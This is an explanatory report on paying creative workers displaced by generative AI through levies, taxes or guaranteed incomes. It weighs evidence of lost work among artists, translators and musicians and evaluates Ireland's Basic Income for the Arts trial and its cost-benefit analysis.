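# Funding creative workers displaced by generative AI through taxes or guaranteed incomes

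## How a scheme to fund displaced creative workers is put together

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or speech on request. Companies train it on enormous collections of existing work, much of which people made for a living, and some of the customers who used to pay those people now use the software instead. Governments, scholars and AI companies have responded with proposals to pay creative workers a regular income, to tax AI, or to fund that income with a tax on AI.

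Creative workers are people who earn money by making or performing cultural work, including commercial illustrators, copywriters, translators and voice actors as well as painters and poets. Displacement is the loss of paid work, or of pay for the same work, because customers can use AI instead. For example, an illustrator has been displaced if she still gets a commission but at half the old fee because the client could have generated a passable image.

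### The path of the money

The state first imposes a tax or a levy, which is a compulsory charge on a particular industry or product, usually for a stated purpose. The money goes into the general treasury or a separate fund. Economists call it earmarking when the law reserves the revenue for one use. An agency then pays the people who qualify under the scheme's rules. In response, companies may raise prices, move abroad or buy less of whatever the state taxes, and recipients may work more, work less or do different work. These reactions partly determine how much money the scheme raises the following year and how many people apply for it.

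Germany has used a levy on firms to help fund social insurance for artists since the 1980s, though not because of AI. Its Künstlersozialkasse arranges pension, health and long-term care insurance for self-employed artists and writers. The artists and writers contribute half the money and the federal budget 20%, according to *Verfassungsrechtliche Beurteilung der Künstlersozialabgabe als Sozialversicherungsbeitrag und als Sonderabgabe* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The remaining 30% comes from the levy, which is charged to firms that use creative work, such as publishers. In 2026 the rate is 4.9% of the fees a firm pays to artists and writers over the year, so a €1,000 illustration costs the firm another €49.

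Germany's labour ministry (BMAS) resets that rate every year from an estimate of what the fund will need (BMAS, 2026). For 2027, its draft regulation starts from a need of €429.5 million, subtracts a surplus of €64.2 million, and arrives at a rate of 5.02% to raise the remaining €365.3 million. This implies that firms will pay roughly €7.3 billion in fees.

The levy applies to fees for all self-employed artists and writers, including those the fund does not insure. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved this in 1987, partly because a levy only on the fees of insured artists would have burdened the firms that hired them and spared their competitors. The judges also accepted that firms might pass some of the cost on to their customers, and possibly to the artists.

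AI creates a problem that the judges of 1987 had no reason to consider. A firm that generates its pictures with software pays no artist, so it owes no levy on those pictures, but the artists it used to hire still need pensions and health care. As AI displaces more artists, the tax base (the amount the state taxes) shrinks. If AI replaced a tenth of that €7.3 billion and the fund's needs stayed the same, the rate would have to rise to about 5.6%, and the firms that still hired people would pay it.

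Researchers can find out how recipients react more easily than how payers do, because a government or charity can hand out payments at random. In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide which applicants receive a payment and which go without as a control group. Because chance alone decides who gets paid, researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the payment, provided the difference is larger than luck would usually produce.

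Mureithi (2026) reports one such trial from the United States in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a piece for the Basic Income Earth Network. The research group OpenResearch gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, a little over 3% of a forty-hour week. The recipients were not specifically artists, and trials of this kind test only the effects of giving people money, not how a tax would affect the companies that pay it.

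### How creative workers earn a living

Many people in the arts don't have one steady job to lose. *National Survey of Artists* (Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) found that 37% of artists in the United States had held two or more jobs in the previous twelve months, and 11% had held three or more. Among those who had worked, half were self-employed in their main job and 48% had held at least one temporary job. Median pay was $15,000 a year from the main job and $4,000 from the second, for those who had one.

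Those medians are low partly because the researchers define artists broadly. They count 18% of American adults as artists, and the median main job took up only 25 hours a week. Still, 23% of the people surveyed earned more than $50,000 from their main job.

Narrower groups are badly paid as well. A study of Chicago published by the MacArthur Foundation (2026) found that creative workers, narrowly defined, earned about $18,200 a year less than people of similar education, background and employment status. The gap shrank as the definition widened. The University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* reports on a survey of more than 1,200 British visual artists, including photographers and illustrators. More than 80% called their earnings unstable or very unstable, and 51% took on other work to get by. Even with several jobs, their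 median income was £17,500 a year, below the national minimum wage. RMIT's *Australia's visual and craft arts sector likened to the gig economy* puts average income from visual art or craft practice in Australia at A$13,937 in 2023–24.

For creative workers who combine freelance bookings with other jobs, displacement seldom takes the form of a dismissal. A voice actor might get eight bookings instead of twelve and pick up more shifts in a café. Most countries designed unemployment insurance for people who lose a job with an employer, so it usually does not help such a person. Under 4% of the artists Rugg and colleagues surveyed had received unemployment income in the previous year. Official statistics can miss the change too. Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone point out in *Basic Income for Artists Programs* that American federal surveys generally classify people by their primary occupation.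 A teacher who illustrates in the evenings is therefore counted as a teacher both before and after losing the illustration work.

Artists had low and irregular incomes long before generative AI, so a low income this year does not prove that AI caused it.

### Four kinds of support

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment to a chosen group, whose members may spend it on anything. One example is Creatives Rebuild New York, which in 2022 set out to pay 2,400 artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months, a total of $43.2 million. According to Woronkowicz and colleagues, the programme chose them by lottery from among low-income artists, with better odds for applicants from disadvantaged groups.

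Basic income goes to everyone, regardless of means or work. Alaska comes close with the dividend it has paid every resident each year since 1982. The amount varies from year to year and usually falls short of what a person needs to live on (White, 2025, *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*). Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts is a guaranteed income, despite its name, because only artists can get it.

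In a competitive grant, a funder chooses among artists and gives the winners a fixed sum, normally for a particular project. The City of Sydney recently awarded 40 artists $25,000 each and, unusually, asked for no project in return. Mureithi (2026) stresses in *Beyond Project Grants* that this is still a one-off payment. Artists already spend much of their time looking for the next opportunity, and the winners will have to start looking again once the money is gone.

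Members of a social insurance scheme pay contributions, often with help from employers or the state, and draw benefits when a listed event happens to them. Members of Germany's Künstlersozialkasse are insured for old age, illness and the need for care, but not for loss of clients. An illustrator whose commissions stop therefore keeps health cover but gets no replacement for the lost fees.

A government could add lost work to the eligibility conditions, but applicants would have to prove it. A freelancer whose income varies from year to year can hardly show how much of a bad year was due to AI. A guaranteed income avoids this problem by paying everyone in the eligible group, though some of the money then goes to artists whom AI has not affected.

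The existing payments to artists came out of pandemic relief and arts policy, and no AI tax pays for them. The first stated goal of Creatives Rebuild New York was to help artists recover from COVID-19. White traces Ireland's randomised trial of weekly payments to artists to the lockdowns, when arts and culture seemed more valuable than usual and the state was already supporting people who could not work. Sydney took some of its inspiration from Ireland. These schemes therefore offer only indirect evidence about displacement by AI, because they show how cash affects artists whose incomes are low and unsteady for any reason.

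### Four reasons for paying

People who agree that creative workers should get money can still disagree about who should pay and which workers should qualify, usually because they have different reasons for supporting the payments.

One reason to fund creative workers is to compensate people for the use of their work in training AI. On this reasoning, the company that trained the AI pays whoever holds the rights to the works it used, regardless of need. A bestselling novelist whose books were used has a good claim even if she has lost no income, while a young voice actor whose recordings were never used has none, even if an artificial voice has taken all the bookings. Levies on AI companies for the use of creative works are often justified this way, but the money does not always go to the rights holders. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy that would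 finance a fund for culture, but individual creators would get no payment for their work, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

Others also start from the fact that AI learned from what people made, but they conclude that the debt is to everybody. The US senator Bernie Sanders argues that "AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth should benefit humanity. The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* describes a bill that would require certain AI companies to give the federal government equity equal to half of their outstanding ownership interests. The owners of AI companies would pay and all Americans would receive payments, so creative workers would get the same as everyone else.

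*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably make long-term income support necessary for much of the workforce. Amodei mentions universal basic income as one mechanism, financed by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

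The case for funding culture as a public good does not depend on AI. Economists define a public good as something that many people can enjoy at once and that is hard to charge for, so markets supply too little of it. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) uses the term more loosely, calling culture a "global public good" and linking it to human rights, and reports that public funding for culture averages under 0.6% of GDP. If culture benefits everyone, taxpayers in general should pay for it, and the money should go to people who make what the public would otherwise lack, whether or not AI has harmed them. A poet with no market to lose qualifies easily, but the case is much harder to make for someone who wrote washing powder advertisements, even though that person may well have lost more work.

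The copywriter's best claim is to insurance against lost work. Those who gain from the replacement, by selling the AI or switching to it, should pay those who lose out. The same argument applies outside the arts, for example to a call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot. American proposals tend to be similarly broad. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax, with some of the revenue going to workers displaced by AI. An op-ed in The American Prospect, a political magazine, calls for a tax on AI providers to fund jobs for the unemployed. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy that data centres consume. Energy use is easy to measure, but it does not show how many people a company's customers have stopped hiring.

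A scheme that made AI companies insure only creative workers would need a further argument. Germany's Constitutional Court let the state charge firms for artists' insurance because artists have long depended on publishers and other marketers to reach an audience. The judges considered this relationship almost symbiotic and held that it gives marketers a responsibility like an employer's. An AI company that sells a substitute for an illustrator's work does not bring that work to market, so the court's reasoning does not automatically apply. Training on the illustrator's pictures might create a link, but the payment would then be closer to compensation for using them.

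A fund that insures creative workers against displacement would also need an estimate of how much work AI is taking, and from whom. A fund set up for the other reasons would not need one. The German ministry can set its levy each year because it can make a comparable estimate of what pensions and health care will cost.

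## How much paid work creative workers have lost to generative AI

Generative AI can displace creative workers by reducing the number of commissions they get or the fees clients pay for the same work. They can also lose licence fees when AI companies train models on their work without paying for it. This loss is separate from displacement, because it can happen even to someone who is fully booked.

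Much of the evidence on displacement comes from surveys with questions like "Have you lost a job to AI?", which don't measure how much income a worker has lost. Suppose an illustrator used to do 20 commissions a year at £400 each and now gets 15 at £350. Her earnings have fallen from £8,000 to £5,250, or by about a third. The survey would put her in the same group as a colleague who lost one job out of fifty, and it would miss the lower fee. The stronger studies compare sales or earnings in markets that AI has entered with those in similar markets that it has not.

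### Illustrators, designers and photographers

Illustrators are among the creative workers with the clearest losses. In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026) reports that 46% had lost work because a client chose AI instead, up 14 percentage points from 2025. More than half said their income had fallen over the previous 12 months. The association also described "tighter budgets" (quoted in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators*, 2026), so fees may be falling along with the number of jobs.

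Some of the remaining work has changed. More than 60% of the illustrators had received a brief or a moodboard (a collage that shows the look a client wants) made with AI, and clients had hired 36% of them to copy an AI-generated picture. Copying jobs still pay, but the client already has a usable picture and can bargain harder.

These figures could be too high, because illustrators who are angry about AI may be more likely to answer the survey, and the association campaigns on the issue. It helped publish a report urging the British government to protect creators from unregulated AI, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The figures could also be too low, because a client who switches to AI usually stops calling without telling the illustrator why. In a separate survey of 380 illustrators, only 21% felt fairly paid, according to Cowan (2026), in *Illustrator pricing in 2026*. ZURB's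 *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common* reports that about 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year. A third of those, or about a fifth of all respondents, called the effect significant.

A 2025 survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide found that income growth was declining (The Daily Cartoonist, *State of Illustration 2025*, 2025). AI may have contributed, but income growth can decline for many other reasons.

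The evidence on photographers is mixed. About 600 members of Britain's Association of Photographers, a fifth of the total, answered its survey in January 2026. 58% said they had lost work to generative AI, but respondents also reported that their income had risen 10% in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The share who had lost work was the same as in 2025, but the average reported loss had more than doubled, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*. Some photographers may be losing a lot while others do well.

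### What happened when a marketplace let AI images in

The best-designed study of lost sales examines a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for websites and articles. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. Mainly because of copyright concerns, it still banned them from "editorial" content, which features real brands or illustrates the news.

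This ban gave Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a control group. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, 395 of them brands such as Starbucks. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in sales under ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with the change under brand names. A slump in advertising would hurt sales under both kinds of keyword, so subtracting one change from the other removes the slump and leaves the effect of AI. The method works only if sales under both would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly did before December 2022.

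Goldberg presented newer estimates at the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* in May 2026. Allowing AI images raised total sales by 82% but cut sales of non-AI images by 28%. The number of artists supplying non-AI images fell by 29%, compared with about 23% in the 2025 version of the study. The artists who stayed responded by moving into niches.

The marketplace charges the same price for every image and gives the artist 33% of it, so a buyer who pays $30 a month for ten images earns the artists about $1 per image. Because the price did not change, the loss came entirely from fewer sales. As a group, people selling non-AI images lost roughly 28% of their income from those images, though some probably made up part of the loss by selling AI images too. The study does not cover customers who cancelled their subscriptions and generated their own pictures, but Goldberg and Lam think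 this was less likely here because buyers pay mainly for reliable sourcing and clear rights.

More artists left markets for pictures that did not show people. Sellers need a recognisable person's legal consent to offer a picture of them, which may be harder to get for an AI image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement helped human photographers stay in the market. In small, specialised markets, AI replaced human production almost completely.

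Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a website where artists post anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool uploaded significantly less. Comic artists cut back less, because a comic needs a consistent style from panel to panel and AI was worse at that. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks from viewers. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from Pokémon, reduced their uploads the most.

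Falling uploads, however, can reflect artists' anger over unpaid AI training as well as lost work. The photographers in the January 2026 survey had cut the number of pictures on their public websites by 46%, and their association thinks the most likely reason is fear that AI companies will copy the pictures for training.

### Writers and translators

Freelance translators and writers of routine text have also clearly lost work. Economists first measured such losses on online freelancing platforms, which keep records of jobs and payments. Two early studies, one by Hui, Reshef and Zhou and the other by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, compared work that AI could do with work it could not, before and after the new tools were released. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic occupations got less work and earned less after image generators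 appeared, and that a good reputation did not protect them. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for image creation fell 17%.

Not everyone found losses at first. In *["Generate" the Future of Work through AI]* (2023), researchers found little effect on image-related jobs.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* suggests that the tools of the time may not have been powerful enough to affect many jobs. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) even reports gains. After an image model leaked, established artists on one art platform received 116% more orders and 65% more revenue, which implies that revenue per order fell by about a quarter. The explanation in 2023 was that customers still needed artists to make small corrections that image generators could not make on their own. Users can now make many of those corrections by typing a request.

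Later studies mostly point to losses. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand for freelance writing and translation had fallen significantly, most of all for short jobs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google Translate had already reduced translators' earnings, mainly because they had less work, as their prices changed little. Some freelancers gained by moving into work that AI made more valuable. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that by 2026 demand had fallen most steeply in coding, content writing and image generation, and that the most experienced freelancers had fared no better than the rest.

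Data from these platforms mainly cover freelancers who find clients online, so the results may not apply to novelists, literary translators or salaried writers.

### Jobs in film, publishing and broadcasting

US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of the industry's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. It is unclear how many of these losses AI caused.

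*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses American data from 2017 to 2024 to test whether artistic occupations more exposed to AI did worse after ChatGPT's release. It measures exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do or help with. Earnings through 2023 showed little sign of a fall, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in some versions of the analysis but not in others. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis adds that working hours responded more clearly than earnings, perhaps because artists were experimenting more without being paid more for it.

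Makridis's result is consistent with Politano's figures, because much of the decline Politano describes came later. Makridis's ranking starts from language models, so it may understate the threat to illustrators, who compete with image generators. Federal surveys can also miss work that people lose from a second job. Makridis, as quoted in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), remains cautiously optimistic but warns that the data cover only the early days of generative AI.

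Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is more optimistic. Adobe's researchers compared American job advertisements six months apart and found that postings for creative professionals had risen, which they call redistribution rather than replacement. Adobe sells AI tools to creative workers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Six months is also a short period, and job advertisements leave out most freelance commissions.

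It is harder to estimate how much work voice actors have lost. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing voice actors, screenwriters, authors and visual artists about AI. Interviews can show how people lose bookings and how they respond, but not what share of all bookings they have lost.

### Why it is hard to blame AI for a particular loss

ChatGPT arrived as the pandemic boom was ending. During the lockdowns people spent more time watching and reading at home, and companies moved more of their business online, so any comparison with 2021 starts from an unusually high point. Copywriters, designers and commercial photographers also depend on marketing budgets, which companies cut quickly when they expect a bad year. A study that compares copywriters with workers who don't depend on advertising could mistake such a cut for an effect of AI.

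Politano notes that mergers among Hollywood companies, the movement of production abroad and the loss of audiences to social media have also hurt film and television, and that newspapers and magazines had been shedding jobs for decades. Politano's main reason for suspecting AI is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is still growing. But audiences leaving television and magazines for social media could also explain that pattern. Media companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by disclosing how they use AI, but they fear a public backlash, and admitting that AI made a work could weaken their copyright in it.

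Makridis found that artists used AI mostly to develop ideas, learn and handle basic tasks. Freelancers have adopted it readily, and *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) examines platform freelancers in Bangladesh who rely on the tools that compete with them. A designer who uses AI to finish a job in half the time may charge less for it but earn more per hour and take on more clients. If competitors match her price, designers who do not use AI lose work to other designers, and surveys and job statistics will not easily show whether AI was the cause.

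A study with a good control group can avoid many of these problems when estimating losses across a whole market, but it cannot identify which artists lost sales to AI. That matters for any scheme that pays people according to what they have lost.

### Musicians and the flood of AI songs

AI music has not yet clearly reduced musicians' income from streaming. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. That was up from 30,000 a day in September 2025, as Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer.

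Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer does not pay for streams that it identifies as fake.

The low share does not show that listeners reject AI music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57% of people had some. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so a service that promoted them might see a much higher share. Deezer's detection tool covers the most widely used music generators but may miss tracks made with others.

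Streaming is only part of a musician's income. A composer who writes background music for advertisements can lose a commission to AI without any change in Deezer's figures.

### The forecast of losses to 2028

The best-known estimate of future losses comes from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which collect royalties for composers, screenwriters and other creators. In *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), CISAC predicted that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, and that losses from 2023 to 2028 would total €22 billion.

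To make the forecast, the consulting firm PMP Strategy first estimated how much of each market AI output would capture by 2028, among both consumers and businesses. It then estimated how much of that would come out of creators' existing income, according to CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual*. Music Business Worldwide's *Market for Gen AI outputs to be worth over 16bn annually* explains that the forecast compares creators' income with what they would have earned if generative AI did not exist, so a 24% loss does not mean that they will earn 24% less than they do now. For music, the predicted loss is €4 billion a year by 2028. If that is 24% of what creators would otherwise have earned, they would have earned about €16.7 billion without AI and would still earn about €12.7 billion with it. In a growing market, their income could rise even if the forecast is correct.

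CISAC, which represents more than 5 million creators, has a stake in the result. It says it commissioned the study to show how much copyright works are worth to AI companies.

So far the prediction for streaming looks too high. PMP Strategy assumed that AI music would earn about 20% of streaming revenue by 2028, according to Side-Line's *Generative AI to slash creators’ earnings by €22B by 2028*. Deezer puts AI music at no more than 3% of streams, a share that would have to grow almost sevenfold in two years to reach that level. Deezer took part in the study and still cites its headline figure, although its own data give little support to the streaming assumption. In film and television, Hollywood has already lost a larger share of its jobs than the 21% of revenue that CISAC expected audiovisual creators to lose. But jobs are not the same as authors' income, and AI is only one possible cause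 of the job losses.

PMP Strategy also assumed that AI would take about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for videos and advertisements. That is more plausible than it sounds, because music libraries work much like stock-image marketplaces. Goldberg estimates that for every 100 images sold before, 182 were sold afterward, and 72 of those were not AI images. AI images would then account for about 60% of sales. Human artists lost only 28% of their sales, because many of the AI images went to buyers who would not otherwise have bought a picture there. If music libraries follow the same path, composers' losses will depend on how many buyers of AI music would otherwise have licensed human music.

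## Ireland's randomised trial of weekly payments to artists

Between 2022 and early 2026, Ireland tested the effects of paying artists through a pilot for its Basic Income for the Arts. It paid 2,000 artists €325 a week and surveyed them alongside about 1,000 applicants who did not get the money.

### How the trial worked

In September 2020 the Irish culture minister, Catherine Martin, set up a taskforce on how the arts could recover from COVID-19. Its first recommendation was a three-year trial of a basic income for people in the arts and live events. More than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022. Officials accepted 8,206 of them, according to *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, by the government researchers Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024). The culture department then drew 2,000 names for the payment and 1,000 for the control group.

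Recipients got €1,413.21 a month, or €16,900 a year, and could keep earning. They paid tax on the money, and the state treated it as self-employed earnings when calculating their welfare benefits. Members of the control group got €650 a year for filling in two long surveys. That is far more than similar studies pay, and Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, think it helps explain why so few people dropped out. After a year, 99% of the recipients and 97% of the control group were still taking part.

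Only 27 of the people drawn for the weekly payment turned it down, but 408 of those drawn for the control group declined, since they would have had to complete all the surveys without receiving that payment. The department drew more names to fill the control group. Its final members may therefore differ from the recipients, for example in how much they needed the €650 offered to the control group.

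Feldkircher and O'Donnell dealt with this by comparing changes over time, using the difference-in-differences method that Goldberg and Lam applied to stock images. In October 2022, for example, recipients worked 8.4 hours a week outside the arts and the control group worked 9.6. A year later, recipients worked 6.4 hours and the control group worked 10.3. Recipients had cut two hours while the control group had added 0.7, so the estimated effect of the payment is 2.7 fewer hours a week. Comparing the groups only in October 2023 would have given 3.9 hours, but 1.2 hours of that gap already existed in October 2022.

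The method relies on a first survey that the payment has not yet influenced. Ireland's first survey didn't fully meet this condition, because the survey website was not ready in time and participants already knew their group when they answered. This may matter most for questions about mood. A year into the trial, 62% of recipients and 74% of the control group said they had felt depressed or downhearted in the previous four weeks. The estimated effect is only 6 points, because about half of the 12-point gap already existed in the first survey. If winning the draw had cheered people up before they answered that survey, the true effect is larger.

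### What changed for the artists

The department repeated the survey every six months. *Basic Income for the Arts* (Feldkircher and O Donnell, 2025) extends the analysis to October 2024, and Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) summarises its results. The six-month estimate of hours spent on creative practice comes from Hot Press' *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* (2023), and two of the two-year estimates come from RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*. Each number in the table is the difference between recipients and the control group.

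| Estimated effect of the payment | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on creative practice | +3.5 | almost +8 | +11 |
| Weekly hours in work outside the arts | −3.3 | −2.7 | more than 3 fewer |
| Monthly spending on creative practice | about +€430 | +€550 | +€250 |
| Share who could not afford basic items | −18.5 points | −20.2 points | about −20 points |

By the second year, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice but only about three fewer on other jobs. Feldkircher and O'Donnell looked for the rest of the time in the first-year data, but found no change in sleep, housework, care, exercise or volunteering, and about one extra hour of leisure. That leaves roughly six hours a week unexplained. Recipients may have taken time from many activities, but too little from each for the survey to detect. They may also have overestimated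 their hours, because they knew the government was paying them to make art.

By October 2024 recipients spent nearly 24 hours a week on creative work, compared with 19 in the control group. Some of this gap arose because the control group's hours had been falling. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. The payment seems to have kept people in the arts who would otherwise have left.

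Recipients also finished more work. At two years they were 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to have completed something new in the previous six months, and on average they had completed 3.9 more pieces. These figures don't measure the quality of the work or whether anybody saw it. Michael Rushton raises the same objection to evaluations of American schemes in ArtsJournal's *How should we evaluate guaranteed income for artists* (2024). Artists naturally like receiving money, he argues, but arts policy should also consider whether it leads to good, interesting art that reaches people. In interviews for Dagg's *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (2025), some recipients said that having time to research, experiment and fail had improved their work. This was their own assessment, however, and many said their engagement with the public had not changed.

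Recipients' monthly spending on their creative practice was up by €550 after one year but by only €250 after two. They may have bought equipment early on that they did not need to buy again.

The clearest gain was in living standards. Irish statisticians count people as deprived if there are at least two of eleven basic items they can't afford, such as a warm waterproof coat or adequate heating. More than half of the artists were deprived when the trial began. After two years the figure for recipients was almost 30%, nearly double the 15.7% for the general population. Most of the people Dagg interviewed treated the payment as a supplement and spent it on rent and bills. Those who relied on it as their main income were still struggling. Some disabled recipients lost medical or disability support when they accepted it, and some people who moved from welfare went weeks with no money because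 their benefits stopped before the first payment arrived.

Recipients' mood also improved. In October 2024, 54% of them had recently felt depressed or downhearted, compared with 75% of the control group. The payments were estimated to reduce depression by 15 points, up from 6 a year earlier, and anxiety by 16 points, up from just over 8. After the first year, Feldkircher and O'Donnell wondered whether recipients were getting used to the money, because most effects had shrunk slightly since the six-month survey. The two-year results make that less likely, at least for mood.

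The payment had no detectable effect on unpaid work, applications for arts funding, artistic residencies or the price of commissions, and the Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports the same after two years. The result for prices is surprising, because an artist who can pay the rent should find it easier to refuse a bad offer, and recipients told Dagg that they did turn down some work. If AI has halved what clients will pay an illustrator, a payment like Ireland's can help her live on the lower fee but probably won't raise it.

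### What the scheme cost and what it returned

The culture department commissioned the consultancy Alma Economics to compare the trial's costs with its benefits. The Irish Government's *Request for Services* specified an analysis "with a focus on the monetisation of impacts", which means putting a price on results that nobody buys or sells. The government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* gives Alma's results year by year.

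The scheme's gross cost from 2021 to 2025 was €114.3 million. Alma subtracted €35.7 million in tax revenue and €6.5 million in welfare savings, which leaves a net fiscal cost of €72.0 million. Most of the tax is probably tax on the payments themselves, since Alma lists tax on recipients' extra earnings separately and puts it at under €1 million. The state therefore took back about a third of the money it gave artists, which lowers the cost to the treasury but is not new wealth created by the scheme.

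| Benefit, 2023–2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Extra income from arts work | 21.8 |
| Income lost from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the extra income | 0.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Recipients' wellbeing | 79.9 |
| **Total** | **100.4** |

Dividing €100.4 million by €72.0 million gives the benefit-cost ratio of 1.39, which the government presented as a return of €1.39 on each euro.

Recipients' extra income from the arts was mostly offset by lower income from other sources. On average, they earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 less from other work, and received €100 less in welfare. Sanders and Piggott calculate that this left them about €120 a month better off before counting the payment itself. They see this as evidence that secure money lets people invest in their future earnings. But RTÉ reports from the same analysis that recipients spent €333 a month more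 on their arts work. If the €500 is income before expenses, recipients gained only about €170 from the arts after expenses, which is less than the €280 they lost from other work.

Alma's table is also hard to match with the €500 figure, because €21.8 million spread over 2,000 people and 36 months is about €300 a month each. Alma may have deducted some costs before entering the income, though the government's press release does not mention any. Using €500 a month instead would add about €14 million to the benefits.

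Most of the remaining value comes from audiences. Alma estimated that people would be willing to pay €16.9 million over three years for the cultural events and activities that the scheme supported. This estimate of the public's benefit from the extra art is less than a quarter of the net cost.

### Whether to count the artists' wellbeing

Without the €79.9 million for wellbeing, the benefits fall to €20.5 million and the ratio to 0.28. Even with the higher figure for arts income, the ratio would be only about 0.48. Whether the scheme's benefits exceeded its costs therefore depends mainly on whether to count recipients' own wellbeing, and what monetary value to give it.

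To put a price on wellbeing, economists often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life on a scale of up to ten. They call a one-point gain for one person over one year a WELLBY, or wellbeing-year. Frontier Economics' *Monetising the impact of culture and heritage on health and wellbeing* defines the WELLBY as a measure of how people think and feel about their lives. Economists then multiply the points gained by a price per point, which researchers can estimate, for example, from the extra income that usually goes with a one-point rise.

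Alma also started from life satisfaction, and its figures imply a value of about €13,300 per recipient per year. After one year, recipients rated their lives more than half a point higher than the control group did. After two years, recipients averaged 7 out of 10 and the control group averaged 6, according to The Journal of Music's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot*. If Alma used a fixed price per point, these results suggest a price of roughly €15,000 to €20,000 a year, which is close to the €16,900 each recipient got.

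In *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, Tim Worstall argues against counting recipients' gains in wellbeing as a benefit. He argues that the scheme made a loss because it bought €16.9 million of art for €72 million. In his view, recipients were happier because they had been given money, which does not justify taxing people who would not choose to pay for the art. Self-reported happiness is also easy to exaggerate, and Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants might have given answers that would help to keep the scheme going. If the true gain in wellbeing were a little more than a third smaller than Alma's estimate, the ratio of benefits to costs would fall below 1.

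However, nearly all of the €72 million went to artists, who spent it on rent, food and materials. A transfer makes recipients richer by roughly as much as it makes taxpayers poorer, so an analyst who counts the loss to taxpayers should also count the gain to artists in some form. Counting the money at face value, instead of pricing wellbeing, would give a ratio of about 1.28. That is slightly too high, because some of the cost was for administration and the control group. Counting wellbeing also reflects that €325 a week means more to someone who can't afford heating than to an average taxpayer.

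The stronger version of Worstall's complaint is that improved wellbeing is not a reason to choose artists over other workers. Nurses' aides or cleaners on similar incomes would probably also be less anxious with an extra €325 a week. Someone who wants the state to fund culture as a public good should therefore look mainly at the value to audiences, and Alma's figures do not show that this value covers the cost. But if a scheme is meant to insure people against displacement, the recipients' wellbeing has to count, because the purpose is to protect them.

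### The missing nine million euros

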